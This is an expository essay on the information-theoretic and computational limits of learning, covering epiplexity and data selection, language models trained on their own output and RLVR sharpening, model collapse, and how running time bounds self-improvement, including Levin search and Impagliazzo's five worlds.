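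For larger datasets they turned to scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many networks. A common form is

L(N,D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that remains however large both become. The other constants depend on the kind of data. With unlimited computation, the area under such a curve for a dataset of D tokens comes to

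S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants for text in 2022, and Finzi and colleagues derived those for images and video from work by Tom Henighan and colleagues in 2020. For text, D₀ is 1.49 billion and β is 0.285, so the formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, for a trillion tokens. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, it gives about 5 billion bits. Replacing the pixels with codes for small patches raises this to about 14 billion, probably because the codes drop fine detail and the network mainly learns what the image shows. These figures are prequential, so they are likely to be several times too high. In Finzi and colleagues' own estimates for a budget of 10²⁵ operations, text is also highest and raw images are lowest.

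They suggest that this helps explain why training on text gives networks abilities that carry over to robotics, mathematical proof and forecasting, while training on images does not. The ranking is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Text contains instructions, arguments and descriptions of many of the tasks the networks are later tested on, and comparing three or four kinds of data cannot separate the effect of this content from that of the amount of structure. The figures also depend on how the data is divided into tokens. A token is one character in the smaller text dataset and one pixel in the images, and the figures change when patches replace pixels.

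### Choosing what to train on

A more practical use for epiplexity is choosing training data. The first evidence came from Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that Yiding Jiang, who co-wrote the epiplexity paper, had published with others in 2025. During training, it gives more weight to the text sources that are currently reducing the loss fastest. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way did better than one trained by ordinary sampling from the same collection, both on seven tasks and on two other collections of text not used in training.

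Finzi and colleagues re-examined these training runs and found that the method had also selected data with higher epiplexity, although nobody had designed it to. But the runs compared two sampling methods, and the better one differed in other ways too. They call the result evidence that the concept is "potentially useful". In August 2026, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* still described the link between epiplexity and performance on unfamiliar tasks as "largely untested".

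That paper tests the link more directly by choosing data to raise epiplexity. Its selection method, EpiSelect, uses scaling laws to forecast how the loss on each source of text will fall, and from this predicts how much more text from that source would increase the prequential area. With the text constants above, the next token adds β × (D₀/D)^β to the area, which is about 0.46 bits after a billion tokens and 0.06 bits after a trillion. The predicted gain from a source therefore shrinks as the network trains on more of it, and pure noise offers no gain because its loss does not fall. A companion method with the same aim, EpiGen, generates data that challenge the network but remain predictable.

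*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports that both methods improve on the best earlier ones. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation, because the intervention was designed to raise epiplexity. Epiplexity itself still may not be responsible for the improvement, since a rule that favours sources with falling losses resembles Adaptive Data Optimization and could work for the same reasons, without involving description length. The paper also proposes that researchers in this area switch their tests to Common Pile, a text collection it describes as more balanced. Results from other groups on that collection would help show how general the improvement is.

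### Structure that does not help with the task

Finzi and colleagues accept that a network can absorb a lot of structure that is irrelevant to what its user wants. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) use epiplexity to compare how much machines learn per unit of energy, and they likewise say that a high value does not guarantee success at reaching goals.

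*Compositional Objectives* examined the problem in September 2026, using a substitute for epiplexity. Neither of the two estimators is cheap enough to guide a network at every step of its training, so Zhang and Levin had proposed a formula earlier in the year that a computer can evaluate on each batch. A fixed random network turns each image into a list of features. A linear fit then uses those features to predict the representation produced by the network in training. If the fit has strengths s₁, s₂ and so on in its independent directions, the score is

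½ Σ log₂ (1 + η sⱼ²),

where η is a constant, and the network trains to raise it.

This score is highest when a fixed total of squared strengths is spread evenly across directions. With η = 1 and a total of 6, the score is 1.4 bits for a single direction and 2 bits for two equal directions. But an even spread does not make a representation useful. The paper proves that two representations can have the same score even though a linear classifier gets every answer right from one and can only guess from the other. This can happen with the pairs (A, B) and (A⊕B, B) from the exclusive-or example, which are equally spread, although a linear classifier can read A⊕B only from the second.

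The paper also reports on networks trained without labels on 1.28 million images, twice for each of three training goals. A linear classifier then used each network's representations to sort images into 1,000 categories. Training with Zhang and Levin's score gave an accuracy of 3.2%. The same score gave 7.0% when the fixed network saw only partly masked versions of the images. The third goal also used masked images, but added information about how the visible parts related to one another and rewarded the network for representations that the fixed network's features could predict. Its accuracy was 3.3%.

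The network with 7.0% accuracy spread its representation over the equivalent of 175 of the 192 available directions, compared with 27 for the third network. In a separate test of how predictable the representations were on new images, a linear fit removed 84% of the prediction error for the third network and only 19% for the one with 7.0% accuracy. The most predictable representation was less than half as accurate on this collection of images. The most evenly spread representation was the best on six of seven classification tests, so representations with more spread were often more useful. All these accuracies are low for this collection, and longer training might change the order. The results also concern Zhang and Levin's formula, whose value can rise without any change in the length of the shortest model.

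One response is to put the task back into the definition, as Noguer i Alonso (2026) does in *Financial Epiplexity* for investors, who only need market structure that helps them predict returns. He counts the bits that a dataset saves in predicting a chosen target, compared with a benchmark, and subtracts the length of the model needed to save them. The result depends on the target, the data's representation and the investor's computing budget. He regards this as a strength, since one investor may find a pattern in prices that look like noise to another. The drawback is that an investor has to choose a target first, while epiplexity was meant to compare datasets before anyone has chosen one.

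## Language models trained on their own output, 2024 to 2026

A language model can generate its own training data. It answers each question in a set several times, keeps the answers it scores highest, and trains on them. This process adds no new information about the world, so by the data-processing inequality the trained model can have no more mutual information with the world than the original had. Yet the trained model often gives better answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening. In their account, the original model could already find good answers through a search that takes a lot of computation, and training stores the results of that search in the model's weights, much as a chess program could replace its search with a table of best moves.

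### Sharpening

A language model gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Computing this probability for a given response is quick, but finding the most likely response can be very slow, because the model produces one token at a time and a likely start may lead only to unlikely endings. Suppose a model starts a two-word answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it chooses among ten equally likely second words, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After "B" it chooses one particular word 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with "A" and misses the most likely answer. Huang and colleagues show that finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP.

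They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a high self-reward, a score that depends only on the model itself. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the logarithm of the response's probability. Let y*(x) be the most likely response to a prompt x under the base model, the model before sharpening. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it produces y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. A δ below 1/2 is enough in practice, because if one response has more than half the total probability, each of its tokens is the most likely at its position, and greedy decoding finds it.

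The most direct method draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the likeliest of them, and trains the model on the ones it kept. This works only if the best response turns up among the N. Huang and colleagues measure how likely that is with the coverage coefficient,

C_cov = E[1/π_base(y*(x)|x)],

where the average is over prompts. A response with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear. If the base model gives its best response a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, the coefficient is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, nearly all of it from the difficult half.

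For a fixed δ, the method needs a total number of samples of about

C_cov × log|Π| / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose between. Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For some sets of models, no method that draws the same number of responses to every prompt can manage with fewer.

The condition is hard to meet for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that require much less coverage, because they accept any response whose log-probability is close to the highest.

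Reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can avoid the coverage condition when the model has a simple structure. In a linear softmax model, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of d known features, apart from a normalising term. An algorithm can therefore infer the weights from the probabilities of a few responses and use them to predict which untried responses are likely. If the best response beats the others by a clear margin, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d, even when the coverage coefficient grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues call the example stylised, because anyone who knew the weights could sharpen such a model by multiplying them all by a constant. It still shows that training can find responses the base model rarely gives.

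Their first experiments involved no training. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and four from Microsoft's Phi family, answered questions from six sets covering mathematics, logic and science. For each question, the researchers drew 50 responses and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random response for every combination of model and question set, but beat greedy decoding for only some. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 responses. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of responses grew, partly because short responses tend to be more probable and leave out the working that leads to a correct answer.

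The researchers then trained two models on the responses they had kept. Relative to greedy decoding, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH (competition problems), 12% on logic puzzles, and 2% on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a margin of error of almost 6 points. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains, but they still show that training can retain part of the benefit of search.

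Sharpening improves answers only if the responses the model rates highest are correct. The theorems do not guarantee this, and a model that is confidently wrong will become more confident in its wrong answers. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's own assessment at the bottom, and observe that systems with more reliable signals have improved more.

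### Reinforcement learning and the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the model's own score with an outside check. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses that pass. The method produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

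Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds little to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

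Researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
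| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model's first attempt at new problems succeeded nearly three times as often, but it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and in programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems within the allowed attempts, while its base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but cannot take it beyond the abilities of its base model.

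Lucky guesses complicate this test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the model's written reasoning on the hardest problems. The base model had given at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 arithmetic problems that it rarely solved, and to five of six of the hardest AIME problems, excluding one unclear case.

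Their results support a weaker conclusion than the one they drew, because pass@256 declined clearly only with longer training. Three of the six training algorithms they compared had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems, and one, Reinforce++, was slightly higher on all three sets of problems tested. These differences are under two points and may be due to chance, but they do not show a loss. With every algorithm, pass@1 also remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so even by their account, making existing abilities reliable could still improve performance a lot.

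Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A version of Qwen trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts allowed. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the stronger model is an outside source of information.

Later work found gains that an overall pass@256 score can hide. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while other problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the total could fall despite the gains. Part of the gain may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and without any training it would have a 23% chance of solving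 the problem in a second round of 256. A further experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing totals. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training can remove a rare correct approach while strengthening common ones. Most of the advantage of the paper's modified method came from keeping the ability to solve problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. The evidence covers one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems. The loss may therefore be a side effect of how developers train models, which they could reduce, rather than a property of reinforcement learning in general.

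Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning whose scores were near zero early in training and clearly positive at the end. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal state of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 saved stages of training, so the model had not come to represent mistakes more clearly. The features found in the first study may not have brought new abilities, and OLMo-2-1B may have changed in ways the classifiers did not test.

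Bangera and Gupta interpret their results as sharpening, but their figures differ from those of Yue and colleagues. On GSM8K, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Training therefore cut the number of problems left unsolved after 256 attempts by more than 40%. The base model solved most of the set, but that does not show it could have solved the problems that only the trained model solved.

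*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides, based on the fact that the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a solution has 60 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 650,000 attempts, so 256 attempts have a 0.04% chance of including a success. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the solution 4.6% of the time, and 256 attempts almost always include a success. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

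By 2026 the evidence no longer supported the general claim that training a language model on its own output cannot take it beyond the abilities of its base model. It also had not shown that the gains usually come from new methods of reasoning. Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so with enough attempts the base model would produce any proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated number of attempts, which makes it a claim about a bounded observer.

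### Imitation, resampling and outside correction

Sharpening depends on choosing among the responses, whereas Zenil and colleagues examine what happens when a model trains on all of its output. Let Q be the old model's distribution and R the new model's. The new model's average loss on the old model's output is the entropy H(Q) plus the relative entropy between Q and R. Training can change only the relative entropy, which reaches its minimum of zero when R = Q, so the new model does best by matching the old one exactly. If a model predicts heads 70% of the time, a successor trained on unlimited output from it will also predict heads 70% of the time.

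Selection changes the distribution that the successor imitates. If a model that predicts heads 70% of the time draws two predictions each time and keeps the likelier one, it keeps heads unless both are tails, so its successor predicts heads 91% of the time. After another round, the figure is 99%. This process adds no outside information, and it improves the model only if heads was right. Zenil and colleagues accept that a loop with a different objective can move in a useful direction, but they count that objective as part of the learning system, so their result is compatible with sharpening. The log n bound on description length still applies if the draws come from a short seed, because the seed, the base model, the selection rule and the number of rounds then determine the final model.

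Real training uses a limited number of samples, which adds a source of loss. Zenil and colleagues study a simple case in which each generation draws N samples from the current probabilities q and adopts the observed frequencies as its new probabilities. They measure diversity as

V(q) = 1 − Σ qᵢ²,

the chance that two independent draws from q differ. After one generation, the expected diversity is

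(1 − 1/N) × V(q).

This is because two draws from the new frequencies pick the same one of the N samples with probability 1/N, in which case they must agree. Otherwise they pick two separate samples, which differ with probability V(q). With 100 samples per generation, expected diversity halves about every 69 generations, and eventually only one outcome remains. Rare outcomes tend to disappear early. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from the first 100 samples, and in this model it cannot return.

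A neural network can assign some probability to things missing from its training data, rather than just copying frequencies. Zenil and colleagues say that their calculation does not describe neural training in general. The calculation isolates one cause of model collapse, the loss of variety that researchers have observed when each generation of a model trains only on the previous generation's output. Keeping the original data or correcting the output can prevent collapse.

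How much outside data does a loop need? Zenil and colleagues let P be the distribution to be learned and have each generation mix a share αₜ of P into the current model:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each step multiplies the remaining error, Qₜ − P, by 1 − αₜ. If the shares of outside data, αₜ, are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, the error falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … of its original size, so it approaches zero even though the shares do too. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, they shrink too fast, and the error approaches half its original size instead of zero. When no share equals 1, the error approaches zero only if the sum of the shares is infinite, and in that case it always does.

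With finite samples, the number of outside samples per generation must also grow without limit. For example, outside samples might make up only 0.1% of a generation's million samples, but those 1,000 would still be more than any earlier generation had.

The paper's September 2026 revision corrects two earlier claims that it describes as too strong, namely that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed level and that a preference for short programs lets a learner escape the data-processing inequality. It also describes its thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". In July, Chen and colleagues had cited "Zenil's impossibility result" as showing that self-training cannot improve a model without limit unless it has a lasting supply of outside signal or builds explicit symbolic models. Their survey relies on the result again in its account of the sceptical position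 and in its list of open problems. The survey therefore attributes to Zenil and colleagues a stronger claim than they now make.

One open problem in the survey is the minimum rate of outside signal needed to sustain improvement. In the mixture model, no fixed positive share of outside data is necessary for a model to approach the distribution those data already represent. This result does not determine how much outside signal a model needs to go beyond its data.

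### Accessible information

The revised paper also defines a quantity that can rise through computation. Suppose a list has 1,024 places, with a 1 in one place and 0 in all the others, and let M be the position of the 1. If every position is equally likely, the list has 10 bits of mutual information with M. An observer who can inspect only the first b of n places will probably find nothing but zeros, and learns on average

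log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits. With n = 1,024 and b = 10, this is 0.11 bits. The observer has about a 1% chance of finding the 1 and learning the position exactly, and otherwise learns only that it is somewhere in the remaining 1,014 places.

Suppose a program reads the whole list and writes the position of the 1 in binary in the first ten places. An observer who inspects those ten places learns all 10 bits, because the program has done the searching that the observer could not do. The mutual information between the list and M is 10 bits before and after the rewriting, so the data-processing inequality holds.

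In general, Zenil and colleagues define accessible information as the most mutual information about M that any procedure within budget b can extract from the data D and background knowledge B:

I_b(M; D,B) = sup I(M; A(D,B)),

where A ranges over the procedures that the budget allows. A larger budget cannot lower it, and it can never exceed the mutual information I(M; D,B). Like V-information, it can rise when a computation outside the budget prepares the data.

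The definition must restrict procedures to those that give the kind of answer the task requires, such as a prediction or a decision. Otherwise, a procedure could copy an encrypted message to its output and count as having extracted nearly all the information in it, because mutual information is defined without a limit on the reader's time. The amount of accessible information therefore depends on both the allowed outputs and the budget.

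Zenil and colleagues tested whether a larger budget improves predictions from the same data. They chose 48 hidden rules from a list of 11,250 that generate sequences of 0s and 1s, and gave several prediction methods the first 16 digits of each sequence. Some methods searched the list for rules that matched those digits, considering longer rules as their budget grew. At the largest budget, a method that gave equal weight to every matching rule predicted 75% of the next 64 digits correctly. Weighting rules by the length of their programs gave 65%, and a small neural network trained on the 16 digits got 54%, little better than guessing. The comparison with the network is unfair because the searching methods had a list that contained the right answer. The more useful result is that the searching methods improved with a larger budget, using the same 16 digits.

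### Outside facts and consequences of rules

The data-processing inequality limits self-training when the target cannot be worked out from the training data. If the data do not mention the result of a particular coin toss, a model's chance of naming it stays at one half without a new observation, however long the model reasons and however many times it trains on its own guesses. The inequality hardly restricts self-training when the target follows from known rules, as the prime factors of a given number do. An observer with unlimited time has no uncertainty about such a target, so the target's entropy is zero, its mutual information with anything is also zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. It therefore does not determine how much a real system can gain by working out the answer.

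The division differs from the usual one between science and mathematics, because some facts about the world can be calculated from existing data. Someone with good data on the orbits of the Earth and Moon can calculate the date of a future eclipse. Whether a new drug causes headaches may also follow in principle from known physics, but researchers have to run a trial because they have no complete description of a patient to calculate from. Many tasks involve both kinds of question. A model that writes software can check on its own whether its code meets a specification, but it needs the customer to say what they want.

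In a second experiment by Zenil and colleagues, a program started with eight digits from a sequence generated by one of the 11,250 rules and added one digit in each of 14 rounds. When it supplied the digits from its own current guess at the rule, its accuracy on later digits ended at 54%. When it received true digits at random positions, accuracy reached 99%, and when it could choose the positions it most needed, accuracy reached 100%. In all three cases, its guess matched every digit it had accepted. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, and eight digits supply at most eight bits, so the program that supplied its own digits lacked information that further computation could not provide.

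AlphaZero falls almost entirely on the other side of the division, so people with opposing views all cite it. Finzi and colleagues say it shows that computation can create information, since short rules led to a large and useful network. Zenil and colleagues reply that its loop was not closed, because the rules and the definition of a win stayed fixed while the network changed, which gave it an independent standard. Yue and colleagues contrast its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, with language models. AlphaGo Zero started from random play in a game with few legal moves, so it could explore beyond its initial behavior, while a language model has so many possible responses that it must rely on its earlier training. These accounts disagree more about what "information" means than about the facts. The result of each game follows from the rules and the moves, so the fixed standard supplied no facts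 beyond the rules. The standard let AlphaZero tell good moves from bad ones, and the rest of the gain came from computing the consequences of the rules.

Mathematics offers the same opportunity on a larger scale. A model can write both the conjectures and the candidate proofs, and, as Zenil and colleagues point out, a proof checker can reject a faulty proof however confident the model is. A formal statement whose proof passes the check follows from the axioms, so the data-processing inequality does not prevent a model from finding it. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

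## Running time as the limit on self-improvement

A program that searches for proofs starts with axioms that already imply every theorem it could find, so it is limited by running time rather than information. Mahoney argues that a self-rewriting program gains only about log n bits in n rewrites. This argument ignores running time and changes considerably when running time is included.

### The log n argument with time charged

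The argument describes the nth version as "start with P₁ and rewrite it n − 1 times". If an average rewrite takes s steps, anyone who wants to use this description must first run about n × s steps. For an observer whose time limit t allows that, a version of the bound still holds:

Kᵗ(Pₙ) ≤ |P₁| + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c.

The bound uses the length of P₁ instead of its Kolmogorov complexity, because computing P₁ from a shorter description might also take too long. For an observer with less time, the argument gives no bound, leaving only the trivial Kᵗ(Pₙ) ≤ |Pₙ| + c, which comes from writing the program out in full.

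Suppose a system rewrites itself a billion times in a year and ends up as a gigabyte of code. Someone with a year on the same machine can rebuild that code from the first version and about 40 extra bits, plus the constant, but with only a day they cannot rerun all the rewrites and may need the whole gigabyte.

The construction that Semenov and colleagues describe guarantees only a small rise in time-bounded complexity, not a gigabyte. It runs every program shorter than 40 bits for 2⁴⁰ steps and takes the first 40-bit string that none of them printed. At a billion billion steps a second, this takes two weeks. No program shorter than 40 bits prints the string within 2⁴⁰ steps, so a system that adds it to its code has gained up to 40 bits for observers with that limit. Each further bit more than doubles the work. The added bits are also useless, because they don't answer any question of interest.

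The gain is easier to recognise in the chess program that replaced its search with a table, because it no longer had to search. The time saved measures that improvement better than either kind of complexity does. The system still had to do the search once to build the table, so its self-improvement is limited by how long it takes to find a better program.

### Universal search

Levin published a general method for finding programs in 1973. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how it works for problems whose solutions are quick to check. The method runs every possible program at once and checks everything they print. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the running time. If some program of l bits finds a solution in time t, including the check, the search finds one within

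2ˡ × t.

A simple variant puts all programs in a list. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The kth program gets one step in every 2ᵏ.

The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the problem. If a fast method of factoring integers exists, Levin's search is therefore already asymptotically fast at factoring them, although nobody knows the method. In practice, 2ˡ makes the search far too slow. If a 30-bit program solves the problem in one second, the search may need 34 years. For a 100-bit program, which is about a dozen characters of code, it may need 4 × 10²² years.

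Suppose a program starts out as Levin's search and rewrites itself into something better. On problems with checkable solutions, whatever fixed program it becomes can be faster only by a constant factor, because the search would eventually have run that program anyway. Complexity theory usually ignores constant factors, so by that standard the program has not improved, even though the constant can be large enough to cut a running time of 10²² years to one second.

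Hutter reduced the factor to 5 with a method that also covers problems whose answers are slow to check. The method spends 10% of its time listing proofs that some program computes the required function within some time bound, 10% calculating those bounds for the given input, and 80% running the program with the lowest bound so far. If someone could prove that a much faster way of multiplying matrices works, Hutter's program would multiply large enough matrices almost as fast without being given the method.

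The extra running time is now a fixed delay, during which the program searches for the proof. Hutter estimates that the delay for a proof of L bits is on the order of 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × L² steps. A 1,000-bit proof would fit into 125 characters, but finding it this way could take about 10³⁰⁹ steps. Hutter warns that notation that hides constants can be "severely misleading".

### Information as saved search time

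Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1980s that a universal searcher should learn from the problems it has already solved. If a piece of code keeps turning up in successful programs, the searcher can give it a short name. This shortens the programs that contain it, so the searcher tries them sooner. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, apply this idea to language models that reason step by step. They consider only tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. A solver with unlimited time could solve such tasks without learning anything, by trying every answer until one passed, so learning is useful only for the time it saves.

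Let h be a sequence of steps that leads to a solution, T(h) its length, and ν(h) the probability that the model gives it. Achille and Soatto measure the cost of finding h by

τ(h) = T(h) / ν(h).

Dividing running time by the probability of success prevents a program from counting as fast just because it made a lucky guess. Suppose the task is to find 60 unknown bits, and a program can check a billion candidates a second. Trying all 2⁶⁰ takes up to 36 years. A second program guesses 20 of the bits at random and tries every value of the other 40, which takes only 18 minutes. But the guess is right in only about one run in a million, so success takes about 36 years on average. The ratio is 2⁶⁰ steps for both programs.

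Knowing 20 of the bits is different from guessing them. Write ℓ(h) for log₂(1/ν(h)), the number of bits the model needs to encode the solution, so that

τ(h) = 2^ℓ(h) × T(h).

If training on data D reduces the code length to ℓ(h|D), the search becomes faster by a factor of

2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)).

Each bit that the data remove from the solution's description halves the search. Saving 20 bits cuts the search of 2⁶⁰ candidates from 36 years to 18 minutes. Earlier solutions could provide this saving. If half of a 60-bit solution is always one of 1,024 known routines, naming the routine takes 10 bits instead of the 30 needed to spell it out. In Achille and Soatto's example, a hint in a prompt that supplies ten useful bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. The same relationship appeared in reverse in the experiment with hidden cells, where the networks' work grew exponentially with the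 number of bits withheld.

The earlier solutions may be the system's own. A program that has spent a year solving problems can store the parts its solutions have in common and use them to search faster the next year, with no outside data except the checks. This calculation gives the amount of computation needed to find a particular answer, whereas accessible information measures how many bits can be extracted with a fixed amount of computation.

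Achille and Soatto also derive a limit on the saving. Suppose a process q generates the past solutions and the new one independently. Past solutions can help with the new one only through the information they contain about q. By the data-processing inequality for Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits saved is at most about K(q), the length of the shortest program for q. One statement of the theorem has an equals sign, but the derivation gives only an upper bound. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning from a simple process can never give more than a constant speed-up.

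The constant can be large. If the process has a 300-byte description, as the rules of a board game might, the saving is at most 2,400 bits. A saving of that size would make the search faster by a factor of 2^2400, a number with 723 digits.

The limit also reintroduces the assumption of unlimited time. The exchange rate holds for the code lengths of an actual model, but Achille and Soatto derive the limit by replacing those lengths with Kolmogorov complexities, which stand in for the best any model could achieve in the long run. A real model can save more than K(q) bits. Suppose that every solution contains the same million pseudorandom bits, which a 128-bit seed determines. The process is simple, so K(q) is small. But a model that cannot work out the seed may have to guess all million bits the first time, and can copy them after that. The limit therefore does not hold for the observers to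 whom saving time matters.

For human writing, Achille and Soatto drop the assumption of a simple source and assume instead that the information shared by two stretches of text grows without limit, as roughly the 0.8th power of their length. They estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens require about 100,000 tokens of training data, but admit that this is far too low for a model trained from scratch.

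### What one-way functions would put out of reach

A useful bit halves a learner's search, but the learner may have no fast way to get that bit from the data. For example, a few messages and their encrypted versions determine a good cipher's 128-bit key but do not help anyone find it quickly.

A program cannot use self-improvement to invert a one-way function efficiently. Suppose a program spends polynomial time rewriting itself and then inverts a function f efficiently. The rewriting and the final version are together one efficient algorithm for inverting f, so f was not one-way. Yampolskiy's informal proof that self-improvement is impossible had the same form but ignored running time. The argument is sound when running time is counted, but it applies only to problems that no efficient algorithm can solve.

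No one knows whether any such problems exist. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds, one for each way the open questions might turn out.

| World | What is true there | What programs can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Find any solution that is quick to check |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding them is also hard | Solve nearly every case that comes up |
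| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but one-way functions do not exist | Learn to imitate an unknown fast program from examples, but solve few other problems by general methods |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a secret over an open line | Keep secrets from one another, if they shared a key in advance |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over an open line | Keep secrets without having shared a key |

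In Algorithmica, where P = NP, a program could recover a 128-bit cipher key by answering 128 yes-or-no questions, one for each bit. The first is whether any key starting with 0 turns a given message into a given ciphertext. Because a proposed key can be checked quickly, P = NP implies that each question can also be answered quickly. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) gives the general version of this argument, which inverts any function that is easy to compute.

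The same method would find programs. Impagliazzo wrote that a computer given examples of an expert's work could find the simplest algorithm that reproduces them, and that it could prove any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write out the proof. A self-improving system could find the shortest program that passes a set of tests within a time limit. The difficulty would be choosing the tests. All this assumes that polynomial-time algorithms are fast in practice, and Impagliazzo deliberately set aside the possibility of an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps.

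Heuristica could be much worse than Algorithmica for a system that improves in stages, even though the two look almost equally good. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to think the problem up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. A problem that took one second to think up then takes two seconds to solve. If its solution leads to a new problem, that problem took three seconds to reach and takes six more to solve. The total time triples with each round, so it reaches about 110 years after 20 rounds. Impagliazzo was writing about mathematicians, but self-improvement has the same structure when each version of a program determines the problem of finding the next.

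One-way functions and pseudorandom functions both exist in Minicrypt and Cryptomania. Pseudorandom functions are fast rules that no efficient learner can pick up from examples, so no efficient system in either world could learn every fast rule, however often it rewrote itself. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best", because at the time it depended on factoring and a few related problems. Cryptographers have since built systems on other problems, but have not proved any of them hard.

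### Learning parity with little memory

For learners with limited memory, a gap can be proved without assuming any conjecture. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) studies a learner who has to find a hidden string x of n bits. Each example is a random n-bit string a and one extra bit, which is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where a has a 1. Each example therefore gives a linear equation in the bits of x. Slightly more than n examples almost certainly determine x, and a learner who stores about n of them can solve the equations by eliminating variables one at a time.

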